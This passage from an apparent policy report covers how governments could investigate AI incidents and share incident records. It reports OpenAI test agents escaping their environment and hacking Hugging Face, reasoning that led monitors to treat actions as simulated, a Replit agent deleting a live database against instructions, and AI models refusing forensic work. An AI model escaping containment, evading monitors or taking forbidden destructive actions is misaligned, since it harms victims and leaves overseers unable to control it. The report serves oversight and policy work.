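These experiments are better evidence than the model's own account of its beliefs, but they have limits. The replays started after the model had already begun to go wrong, and other AI models simulated the later responses and graded many of the results. Anthropic was also investigating itself, although its revised account is less flattering than the first and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check. It searched its training records for a single root cause and did not find one.

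Nobody outside OpenAI could test the main model in the Hugging Face case by changing one condition at a time to see what stopped the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model. Because OpenAI did not delete it, an investigator with enough authority might be able to have it restored in a secure laboratory.

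Preparing for outside scrutiny also helped Anthropic in its search for further cases. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, and this led them to a fourth incident, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Recommending a repair that works

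OpenAI's first fix lasted about two days. On 5 and 6 July it blocked the weak points agents had used on the server and tightened access, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. The next day agents were exchanging messages on the new server by another method, and they soon found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. The company had fixed a software flaw, but the agents were still persistent and still had impossible tasks.

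OpenAI's later plan covers more of the causes and includes tighter network controls, monitoring of the agents' reasoning, changes to training and a central incident response process. AISI is also restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, and will check that its tasks have a legitimate solution.

Fixes also need testing. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts and found that those able to block an action as it happens would have reliably caught the behaviour. Those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it in Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A regulator that accepted "we now monitor the model's reasoning" as a remedy without testing it could not have known that the monitor would fail.

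### What the victim's government could find alone

If Hugging Face's own government had investigated without OpenAI's help, it would have started with Hugging Face's logs, from which it could have learned what the intruders had taken and which accounts they had used. The next clues led to a machine the agents had also hacked, which another company had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. Some requests came directly from OpenAI's servers, so a careful analyst might have suspected a connection, but would still have been far from knowing that OpenAI's own test agents were responsible.

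| Evidence | What investigators can learn from it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the attacked servers | What the intruders did and took | Victim |
| Records of machines used along the way | Where the attack came from | Cloud provider and its customer |
| Agents' transcripts and messages | How the agents worked together and what reasons they gave | Developer |
| Prompts, permissions and disabled safeguards | Which conditions made the attack possible | Developer |
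| Training records | Why the model tends to behave this way | Developer |
| The model | Whether the behaviour recurs under other conditions | Developer |

Even the victim's share of the work needs a capable AI model. Fortune reports that Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which gave them an unfiltered version. A ministry without such an arrangement would be in Hugging Face's position, so it should choose and test an open model before an emergency.

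### What a visiting team could supply

A visiting team could bring most of the skills that a small state lacks. Three people did the outside investigation of the Hugging Face case, spending six days on site and more time writing. They knew which records to ask for, noticed that the first selection was incomplete and devised a test of the final selection. A government with two or three specialists could not easily do this alone, but it could lend one of them to such a team.

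The team depended on OpenAI for the records, the model and staff who understood the company's systems. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and needed one of them to help examine the message board's remaining 18.8 million entries. The company also set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that the fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions on drafting and redaction. A state-backed team with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this fear because it would depend less on invitations.

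Investigators can get better terms without a law. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

The victim's country could help too. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour but relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the damage. A national cyber response team already has the skills to check those details on the victim's servers, and could do so while the visitors worked at the developer's offices.

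## Combining incident records from many countries

An investigation explains one failure, but it cannot show whether the same thing is happening in other countries. To find out, somebody has to combine records from many countries, and at present those records are barely compatible.

Suppose coding agents start deleting customers' databases in five countries, and each government receives a few reports. To turn those reports into a shared finding, the governments have to:

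1. agree on what counts as an incident;
2. record the same facts about each one;
3. remove duplicate reports of the same event;
4. classify the events that remain;
5. group those that seem to have the same root cause;
6. compare the number in each group with a baseline, meaning the number they would expect in an ordinary month;
7. send the result back to officials who can act on it.

Much of this is clerical work, but a mistake early on can ruin the statistics later.

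### One event under three definitions

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this among 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. If the OECD, EU and Californian definitions had all applied to the event, they would have counted it differently.

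| Definition | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | 1 | Lost data is harm to property, and the harm need not be serious |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | 0 or 1 | Harm to property must be serious |
| California, "critical safety incident" | 0 | Nobody died or was hurt, and the event did not show a higher catastrophic risk |

Even if the loss were serious, the EU might receive no report, because neither Article 73 nor Article 55 clearly covers a coding agent.

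If agents did the same to ten customers in each of five countries, the OECD's definition could give 50 incidents and California's would still give none. The figure of 50 also depends on what counts as one incident. Kumar and colleagues record a whole campaign once, however many victims it has. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts each harmful event or continuing episode, including any lawsuits that follow, as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures among the field's open problems.

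Near misses also make national records harder to compare. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". When Mengesha and colleagues checked the OECD's monitor in 2026, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. At that ratio, a country that counts both would report 58% more events than one that counts only incidents.

Countries with different laws could still combine their incident records if they recorded events under the broadest definition, noted the deaths, injuries, losses and type of system involved, and applied each legal definition afterwards. The Replit case would then be in the combined records, but California's officials could leave it out of their own total.

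### The OECD's common form

The OECD has designed a common form so that incident records from many countries can be combined. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others. Only seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory.

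| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether somebody used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant OECD principles |
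| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; how widely the system is in use |
| Data | None | Link to training data |
| Model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between AI systems |
| Task | None | What the system does; how autonomous it is |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; further information |

A short list of mandatory fields makes it easier for an ordinary person to submit a report. But the date, country, product and developer are all optional, and an analyst needs them to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Someone could file a valid report that "a chatbot" gave somebody dangerous medical advice, without saying which chatbot or when. Perset and colleagues allow other bodies to make more fields mandatory. A group of states that wanted to pool reports should start by requiring those four,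 and accept "unknown" as an answer.

The form's main user so far is the OECD, whose software fills in some of the fields from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a process for the public to submit reports using the form is still in development. Perset and colleagues only encourage national authorities to test the form, and no government appears to have adopted it as its official form.

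The European Commission wrote its own templates, although one of its officials co-chaired the OECD's expert group on incidents. Its template for high-risk systems requires the product's registration number and software version, and separate dates for the start, end and detection of the incident. These details are more useful for matching reports than the OECD's mandatory fields. But Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's template covers harm to users, while the OECD's covers children, workers, businesses and others who may never have used the system. An office could convert most EU reports into the OECD's format, but would often lack the facts to convert OECD reports into the EU's.

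Public incident databases are also hard to combine because their fields differ. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository in May 2024. Only six fields were compatible: the identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. One database had no field for the country, and the other had none for the people harmed.

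### Removing duplicates

Duplicates are common even in a small collection. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidate records, of which 115 were duplicates. They looked for similar titles and for shared identifiers, sources, quotations and dates, and a person then checked every proposed match.

The OECD's software collects articles about an event for four days. It then compares a summary of the event with the ten most similar ones on file, using a language model to determine whether any of them belong together. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a lawsuit two years after a death can look like a new death.

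Mengesha and colleagues also ran their search on chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Matching incident records by company often fails too. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which gave 9,001 incidents after they merged duplicates. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious actors or misuse, 1,706 (45%) had no organisation named as the AI system's provider or deployer, so an analyst could not match them by the developer's name.

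When several countries pool their records, analysts also have to distinguish duplicate reports from repeated incidents. If Malaysia and the UK both submit the same article about the same victim, analysts should remove one report. If each country reports a different victim of the same faulty filter, analysts should keep both reports and link them, because the repetition is evidence that the fault is widespread. The AI Incident Database calls such a repeat a "variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as a new event with similar causes and harms to an earlier one. The database's editors would struggle to keep up, though, if many governments began sending reports.

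### Grouping by harm and by cause

Some taxonomies sort incidents by the harm done. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group, separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones. A taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has seven broad areas and 24 narrower types. Other taxonomies sort incidents by cause. Goals, Methods and Failures records what the AI system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically, and marks each answer as known or possible. MIT's causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release.

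A taxonomy of harm would class the Replit case as a loss of property, along with a database that a hacker destroyed by hiding instructions in a web page, although the two would need quite different fixes. A taxonomy of cause would separate them. It could also connect events that look unrelated, such as a leaked medical file in one country and a fraudulent payment in another, if both happened because an agent obeyed instructions hidden in an email.

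Grouping incident records by cause is better for finding a shared fault, and grouping them by harm is better for deciding which ministry should respond. Sidhu and colleagues see no need to choose, since a record can have several labels. They consider conflicting definitions the more serious problem because definitions determine legal duties.

The people who file incident reports seldom know what caused the incident. Ezell and colleagues found that public databases have only enough detail to sort incidents into broad categories and spot trends. The OECD's form has a mandatory field on how the AI system relates to the incident, but an engineer could not work out what to repair from options such as "direct cause", "failure to act" and "human error".

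A practical compromise is to group incidents first by what outsiders can see: the product, what it did, what triggered it and whom it harmed. Kumar and colleagues record much of this for AI agents, including whether the agent acted by itself or a person acted on its advice. They could not analyse whether safeguards had worked, because their sources contained too little information about this. Investigators could add the root cause later, for the few groups that seem worth the effort.

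Categories also have to be narrow enough to guide regulators. One of MIT's 24 types, lack of robustness, covers both crashes of Tesla cars and the poor performance of robots in Tesla's factories. A road safety agency that saw a rise in that category would have little idea what to inspect.

People also apply the same categories differently. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether incidents matched a precise question, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for driverless cars and 0.68 for chatbots. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models classify types of risk and got 0.88 to 0.90. The tasks differed, and both models came from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes. Still, one model with one set of instructions would probably be more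 consistent than five ministries, provided people checked a sample in every language.

### What pooled counts can detect

Once countries have comparable groups, they can check whether the number of reports is unusually high. Suppose each of five countries normally receives one report a month of a particular failure, and this month each receives three.

The usual model for monthly counts of incident reports is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If a country expects λ reports a month, the probability of exactly k is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!. For a country that expects one report a month, the probabilities of zero, one and two are about 36.8%, 36.8% and 18.4%. The probability of three or more is therefore about 8%, so the country would see such a month roughly once a year by chance, and its officials would have little reason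 to worry.

Together the five countries expect five reports a month, and this month they received 15. At the expected rate, the chance of receiving 15 or more in a month is about 0.02%, or once in 4,400 months.

The difference matters even more when officials watch many kinds of failure at once. If a country watches 500 kinds and raises an alarm at three reports, it will have about 40 false alarms a month. Checking them will take two analysts working full time if each alarm takes a day. The pool, which raises an alarm at 15 reports, will have about one false alarm every nine months.

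A country could reduce its false alarms by waiting for more reports, but it would then miss most real problems. The last column below shows the chance of an alarm in the first month if the true rate triples everywhere.

| Who is watching | Alarm at | False alarms a month, for 500 kinds of failure | Chance of noticing a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 3 reports | 40 | 58% |
| One country | 6 reports | 0.3 | 8% |
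| Five countries together | 15 reports | 0.1 | 53% |

A pool can therefore detect a tripling about as often as a national system with a low alarm threshold, with almost none of the false alarms. Pooling also makes it possible to estimate the normal monthly rate sooner. After a year, one country has about 12 reports, which give an estimate with a standard error of about 29%, while the pool has 60 reports and a standard error of 13%.

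Pooling can also hide a local problem. If one country's count jumps to seven while the other four stay at one, the total is 11 and the pooled alarm doesn't go off. This could easily happen if a safeguard failed only in Swahili. Countries can catch such cases by keeping a national alarm at six reports alongside the pooled one.

### Where the calculation fails

These figures hold only if each report describes a separate event. If the five countries take their reports from the same international news stories, each event will appear five times. The 15 reports then describe only three events, where one is normal, and the chance of that is again 8%. The pool would produce as many false alarms as a single country, but its members would be more confident in them.

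Real records fall between full independence and complete duplication. Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted by itself involved actual harm. The 95% interval would be 20–29% if the records were independent, but it widened to 15–38% when they allowed for records that came from the same website. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving actual harm. By a rough calculation, the 336 records contain as much information as about 50 independent ones. If the reports in the five-country example were as closely related, a count of 15 would be less than two standard deviations above normal, instead of four and a half.

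The calculation also assumes that the number of users stays the same. If three times as many people use a product this month, the countries should expect 15 reports. Use can grow that much, though over a year rather than a month. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Monthly user numbers from the companies would improve this monitoring more than any statistical refinement, and would be much less sensitive to share than incident logs.

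Reporting habits can change too, for example after a new law or a famous lawsuit. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. A country that always records one case in ten can still detect a doubling, but not if it starts to record two in ten. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of coverage instead of the number of stories. This corrects for the general growth in news about AI, but a theme's share can also fall because journalists write more about another theme.

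Finally, it is hard to assign incidents to a month. Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began for fewer than half of their 9,001 incidents. Where they also knew the date a database gave its record, the median gap between the two dates was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was more than 485 days. An alarm based on public records would often come about four months late, and a batch of old cases could set it off. Reporting incidents directly to governments by a fixed deadline would help more than better software.

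### Five questions about AI harm

Mengesha and colleagues have tried to work around some of these problems with public data. They begin with a question in four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. If exposure is growing, they call the problem "escalating" when harm per use is also growing and "mitigating" when it is falling. If exposure is falling, they call the problem "concentrating" when harm per use is growing and "receding" when it is also falling. If the evidence is too weak for any of these labels, they call the question unclassifiable.

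They tested five questions and could classify two.

| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot conversations that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it | Up 1.7 times | Up 3 times | Mitigating |
| US driverless-car incidents with injury or property damage | Up 1.9 times | Up 3.3 times | Mitigating |
| Data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms | Unclear | Unclear | Unclassifiable |
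| US wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | Unclear | Up, by an uncertain amount | Unclassifiable |
| US victims of deepfake investment scams | Probably up | Probably up | Unclassifiable |

The result for driverless cars is the more convincing of the two because American law requires companies to report certain crashes and the industry estimates how far its cars drive. Recorded incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

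The chatbot result depends much more on assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figures on how often its models respond badly, filled in the gaps and applied them to every company's chatbots. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. They then assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew thousands of possible values by computer. This gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". For driverless cars, with smaller assumed errors, the weight on "mitigating" was 91%. The weights depend on the assumed errors, which the researchers describe as rough.

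The question about financial firms shows that partial data can mislead. In a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to noise and changes in who supplied the data. Attacks and scams are also hard to measure because nobody counts the attempts that fail.

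None of the five tests combined reports from different governments, so they provide little evidence of how well a pool would work, but they do indicate how much labour is involved. Each question takes one to two hours, so running 500 of them every month would occupy between three and seven full-time analysts. Few small states could spare that many analysts, but five states could share them.

### Sharing confidential records

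The most useful records are usually those that governments are least free to share, because they may contain private conversations, trade secrets or instructions for getting past a safeguard. One of the OECD's seven mandatory fields is the identity of the person who submitted the report, including an email address. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats reporters' anonymity as a separate design choice. A national office could withhold the person's name and share only their role, with almost no loss to the analysis.

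The rest of the record is harder to protect. States have several ways to share what they know without handing over everything.

| Method | What the others receive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Monthly numbers for each kind of failure | Little work, but nobody can check for duplicates or look for causes |
| Summaries | A short account and the common fields | Some staff time, and the loss of details the writer thought unimportant |
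| Redaction | The record with sensitive parts removed | Many hours of skilled work, and a risk of missing something |
| Analysis where the data sit | The answer to a specific question | Compatible software and trained staff in every country |

Summaries are probably the best place to start, but their writers have to guess what will matter. An official who leaves out a prompt's odd wording because it seemed trivial may remove the one detail that connects the case to four others.

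Redaction keeps such details, but it takes much longer. No official could redact one of the longer transcripts from the Hugging Face case line by line. Software can help, but mistakes are hard to undo once a record has crossed a border. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Removing the developer's name also makes duplicate records harder to find. The states could replace each name with an agreed code, but there are so few frontier developers that a reader might soon work out which code belongs to which developer.

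With the last method, each country's records stay on its own computers. An analyst at a shared office writes a query, such as how many reports since June mention a certain jailbreak. Each country runs the query, checks the answer and sends back a number. The countries with the fewest technical staff would find this hardest, so the others might have to provide the software and training.

Answers can also reveal confidential information. If someone asks for the number of reports from all companies, and then for the number from all companies except banks, the difference may identify a particular bank. Statistical offices often avoid this by not publishing small numbers. That would defeat the purpose here, because a country that expects one report a month will have fewer than five in more than 99% of months.

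Cryptography offers a better solution for simple totals. Each of the five countries splits its count into five random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each country then adds up the five numbers it holds and publishes the sum. The five sums add up to the pooled count, but no published figure reveals what any one country reported. However, this method also conceals mistakes. If a clerk types 13 instead of 3, the pooled count will trigger an alarm and nobody will be able to trace the error.

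A sensible arrangement would reserve the most laborious methods for the few cases that need them. Countries could share counts and summaries of all incidents every month, redact full records only when a pattern appears, and run queries on the most sensitive material where it is stored. In the five-country example, they would redact 15 records instead of every report on 500 kinds of failure.

### Sending the findings back

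A finding is useful only if it reaches an authority that can act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing regulators could address some of the risks that a reporting system uncovers, without new powers specific to AI. For example, a consumer agency could act on a faulty product, and a bank supervisor could act on a payment agent that follows instructions from strangers.

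The message to the five governments about the deleted databases should state the product and version, what triggers the fault, how confident the analysts are, and whether they have allowed for duplicates and growth in use. It should also explain how to reproduce the failure safely. The OECD's form has an optional field for this, but members of the public will often be unable to fill it in, so somebody at the shared office would have to work out the steps.

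Each government could then test the product itself and report what happened. Those that find no problems should reply too, because otherwise the analysts cannot tell a country where the agent behaves well from one where nobody checked.

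## When one country should alert others

When analysts find a pattern, or one country suffers a single bad failure, an official has to decide whether to tell other governments, usually before anyone is sure of the cause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this decision in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and try it on ten incidents. They reduced 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, to eight criteria.

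### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The official applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries have to coordinate their response. "Alert" means other countries should have the information, or a country needs technical help. "Discard" means the incident needs no international response, though the national authorities may still have substantial work to do.

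Suppose an AI agent schedules operations for hospitals in Kenya, Peru and Portugal. After an update it starts cancelling urgent operations, and several Kenyan patients get worse. A Kenyan official might respond as follows.

| Criterion | What it asks | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes, the agent's log shows the cancellations |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military AI? | No |
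| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | No, the developer can still switch the agent off |
| 4. Pattern | Do earlier incidents share the root cause? | Yes, Peru had the same fault last week, so the official assesses both together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") out of 5? | Injury: level 3 in Kenya alone, level 4 with two deaths in Peru |
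| 6. Spread | Does containing it take several countries? | Yes, Portuguese hospitals use the same version |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Already decided |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that threatens others? | Already decided |

The outcome is "escalate" because the harm is severe and has to be contained in several countries. If nurses had caught every cancellation in time, nobody would have been hurt and the eighth criterion would have led to an alert instead. The official would have discarded the case at the first criterion if a clerk had cancelled the operations by mistake.

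The seventh criterion matters when the harm is less severe but nobody can undo it. It covers whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control of the system, restore the data and machines, and reverse the effects on society. For example, a hospital cannot take back leaked medical records the way it can restore a deleted appointment list from a backup.

Kenya could not have answered all of these questions alone. Only the developer knows whether it still has control and which other hospitals run the same version, and the link with Peru is visible only if someone combines the two countries' records. Using only its own files, the Kenyan ministry would have seen level 3 harm from one faulty product.

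### Reports that do not wait for harm

The third criterion draws on the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which nearly all countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). A country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype within 24 hours of assessing it. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report it if at least two answers are yes.

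A list of events that countries must always report takes the decision to notify away from people who may have reasons to delay. A health official who finds one case of smallpox can report it without first estimating how many more will follow or persuading a minister who is worried about tourism.

Gomez and colleagues think the same treatment is justified for an AI incident when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. For instance, a developer might notice that its chatbot has helped someone with a nerve agent but would not see what the person did next.

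The analogy with disease is weaker for recognising a case, because a laboratory can test for smallpox but no such test exists for loss of control. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, yet OpenAI could still shut them down once it noticed. One government might call that a loss of control and another a badly built test. A chatbot's help with weapons can also range from textbook chemistry to a working recipe. Theft of weights is the clearest of the three triggers because a copy has either left the company or it hasn't, although the company may take months to find out.

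States would need to agree beforehand on worked examples of when to alert others. They would also need somewhere to send alerts, since AI has no equivalent of the WHO.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking when each would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

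| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news sites that used generative AI | Escalate |
| The Pravda network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
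| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

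The Moltbook case illustrates what an alert is for. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The actual harm was modest, at level 2 or 3, but a criminal who found the database first could have raised it to 4 or 5.

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. The harder cases exposed four faults in how laws define incidents, and the framework has some of the same faults.

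Most reporting triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require harm to have happened already. If a developer reports stolen model weights only after the thief has hurt someone, the best time to act has passed. Gomez and colleagues quote SB 53's whistleblower definition in their criticism. The definition for company reports is narrower, so the criticism applies to it even more strongly.

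The ricin case shows a related problem in their own procedure. They discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and because the accused already knew some toxicology. That may well have been right. But because the question about causation comes first, a suspected weapons case in which AI's role is unknown is never tested against the criterion meant to avoid waiting for proof. Treating "unknown" as grounds for an alert would fix this with little downside.

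Judging events one at a time can lead to ratings that are too low. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at level 2 or 3, but all the images together at level 4 or 5. The fourth criterion copies a rule in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks and other financial firms to add up computer incidents that share a root cause.

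However, two of the five escalations in the table of outcomes, the Grok and chatbot cases, rest on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe overall. Elsewhere in the paper, neither case reaches level 4 in any category when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions. Both score 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores. The researchers were probably right, but another assessor who followed the scale strictly could have reached a different outcome.

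Some legal thresholds for AI incidents are too hard to test in time. One of the AI Act's triggers is a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer on a night shift has no practical way to check. SB 53's numerical thresholds for casualties and damage are easy to check but miss a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA's thresholds fall in between, and include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and effects in at least two EU countries. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for the legal wording before an incident happens.

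**Treating continuing harm as one event.** OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no start date and always affects people in more than one country, so an official who applied the criteria literally would have to escalate it either every week or not at all.

Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. The alarm in the five-country example works the same way. It requires agreed categories and continuous data, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have published one-off studies of overlapping but different problems. The tolerance also has to be low enough, because if regulators adopt today's rate as normal, a serious but stable harm will never set off the alarm.

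Better data from developers would not have revealed everything. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, which left no recognisable trace in any one developer's systems.

The test is weak evidence of how the criteria would perform in use. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They acknowledge that ten cases cannot represent every risk, that other assessors might decide differently, and that exercises with several parties would give better evidence. They also picked notable incidents, so the test doesn't measure how often the criteria would raise false alarms. If officials escalated half of the incidents that the AI Incident Database logged in 2025, they would escalate one about every two days. The real share would surely be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

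### The US–China incident channel

The most prominent attempt to set up an alert channel is between the United States and China. After meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted "an incident line" between the two countries. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, the next step would be shared protocols for the most serious threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

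Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments announced that they would set up the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House fact sheet calls it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese announcement is just as brief (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

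Bessent has since said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. As of mid-November, public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The meaning of "incident" is also unclear. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

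Bessent and He lead the wider AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue senior attention, but a trade dispute could interrupt it, and neither man's staff is an obvious choice to take a call at night about an attack on a power grid.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent singled out an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November (the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). In early December neither government had said whether the channel was working (Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*), so nobody outside the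 two governments can tell whether either has used it.

Earlier direct lines between the US and China have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the proposed AI alert system, because the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities and do not have to trust each other first. He wants named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the Straits Times article that quotes him, notes that the plan does not include companies.

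Their absence matters because the companies would usually know first. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. OpenAI noticed the real break-in only six days after it ended, so Washington could not have warned Beijing before then. Meanwhile, Beijing might have found requests coming from an American AI company's servers and suspected a deliberate operation. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this danger in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not an attack.

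In that situation, asking the other government a question would be more useful than sending it a warning. If Beijing had asked about the traffic on the day the attack ended, Washington could have asked OpenAI to check its servers, and the company might have found its agents almost a week earlier. Governments should therefore use the channel for inquiries as well as alerts, and each needs a contact at every large developer who can answer inquiries at any hour. The Chinese government might have an advantage here, since its rules already require network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours.

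### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

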